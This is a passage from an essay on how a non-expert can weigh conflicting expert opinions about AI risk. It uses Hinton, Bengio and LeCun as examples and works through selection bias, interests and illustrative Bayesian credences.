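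Hinton and Bengio can both recommend precautions without claiming to know what will happen. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, Hinton says that nobody really knows, and that he is "just sounding the alarm". Bengio compares the debate with one between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939. Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction and that the conservative course was to play it down. Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Hinton and Bengio's expertise supports the claim that the danger is plausible more than it supports any particular probability.

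The sceptics have the same limitation. LeCun's expertise covers whether language models are likely to lead to human-level intelligence, but his comparison of AI with jet engines relies on the history of another technology, and his explanation of where the desire to dominate comes from relies on biology. People who study AI safety have thought more about control than most neural network researchers, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Goldman warns that outsiders find it especially hard to detect a bias that most of a field shares.

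The reader can allow for this by trusting the experts more on some parts of the question than on others. Hinton and Bengio might persuade her to expect human-level AI much sooner, which alone would raise her estimate of the risk over the next 20 years. But she needs a separate reason to change her mind about how dangerous that AI would be, such as an argument about control that she herself finds convincing.

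### The researchers who did not turn

The calculation so far also leaves out the researchers who didn't turn. Suppose a journalist searches among a thousand AI researchers and writes about two who have become alarmed. If a fifth of them would have become alarmed even without any real danger, he was practically certain to find two, so his article is almost no evidence about the danger. This is true even if both researchers are honest and careful. Ballantyne makes a similar point about a lawyer who looks for experts to support her side. A juror may give their testimony less weight because of how she chose them, even if none is biased.

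Hinton and Bengio are better evidence than two names from such a search, because they were already among the field's most eminent researchers. But if we take the three Turing Award winners as our sample, we have to count LeCun too. Bengio did so himself in an interview published by WNYC Studios, where he said that experts such as LeCun were saying the opposite of what he and Hinton said, and that "we don't understand well enough" how great the risk is.

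With the same invented numbers, LeCun had a 40 per cent chance of not turning if the danger is real and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Counting him therefore halves the odds that the danger is real, and the reader's credence falls from 24 per cent to 14, the same as after only one researcher had turned. Adding Ng would lower it further, and adding someone who later became worried would raise it. A person could reach almost any answer by choosing whom to count, so it is better to decide that before finding out what they think. The AI Impacts surveys come closer to this because they invite people based on their publications, though those who reply may still be unusual.

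LeCun's research programme and years of public scepticism give some reason to think he would have stayed calm even if the danger were real. Money can matter too. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of reports with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company funding. This is a reason to be wary of an expert whose employer has an interest in his conclusion, as Meta had in LeCun's. But LeCun kept the same opinion after he left Meta, so his salary probably doesn't explain it.

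If the reader decides that LeCun would have stayed calm anyway, she should ignore his opinion and return to 24 per cent. If she explains away Hinton's and Bengio's warnings but accepts LeCun's reassurance, she ends up at 2.6 per cent. If she explains away all three opinions, she returns to 5 per cent. Her answer can vary about ninefold depending on whose opinions she chooses to explain away, which is a good practical reason to follow the symmetry principle.

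This is hard to do. Psychologists have found that people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves, partly because they judge others by their behaviour but look inward to judge themselves. Ballantyne compares the problem to flying a small plane at high altitude, where a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's judgement while she feels clear-headed, so she needs an instrument to check her oxygen. A reader who feels sure she has been fair to LeCun and Hinton likewise needs some outside check, such as asking someone who disagrees with her to apply the same test.

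Experts on both sides of a dispute may be biased by their interests, and Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether this leaves laypeople in a hopeless position. It needn't, because an expert with an interest in a conclusion can still be more likely to reach it when it is true. Goldman suggests checking whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other has no reply. But a quick, fluent answer may only mean that the speaker is a practised debater. The test also doesn't clearly favour either side in this dispute, since Bengio and LeCun have both answered many of the objections to their views.
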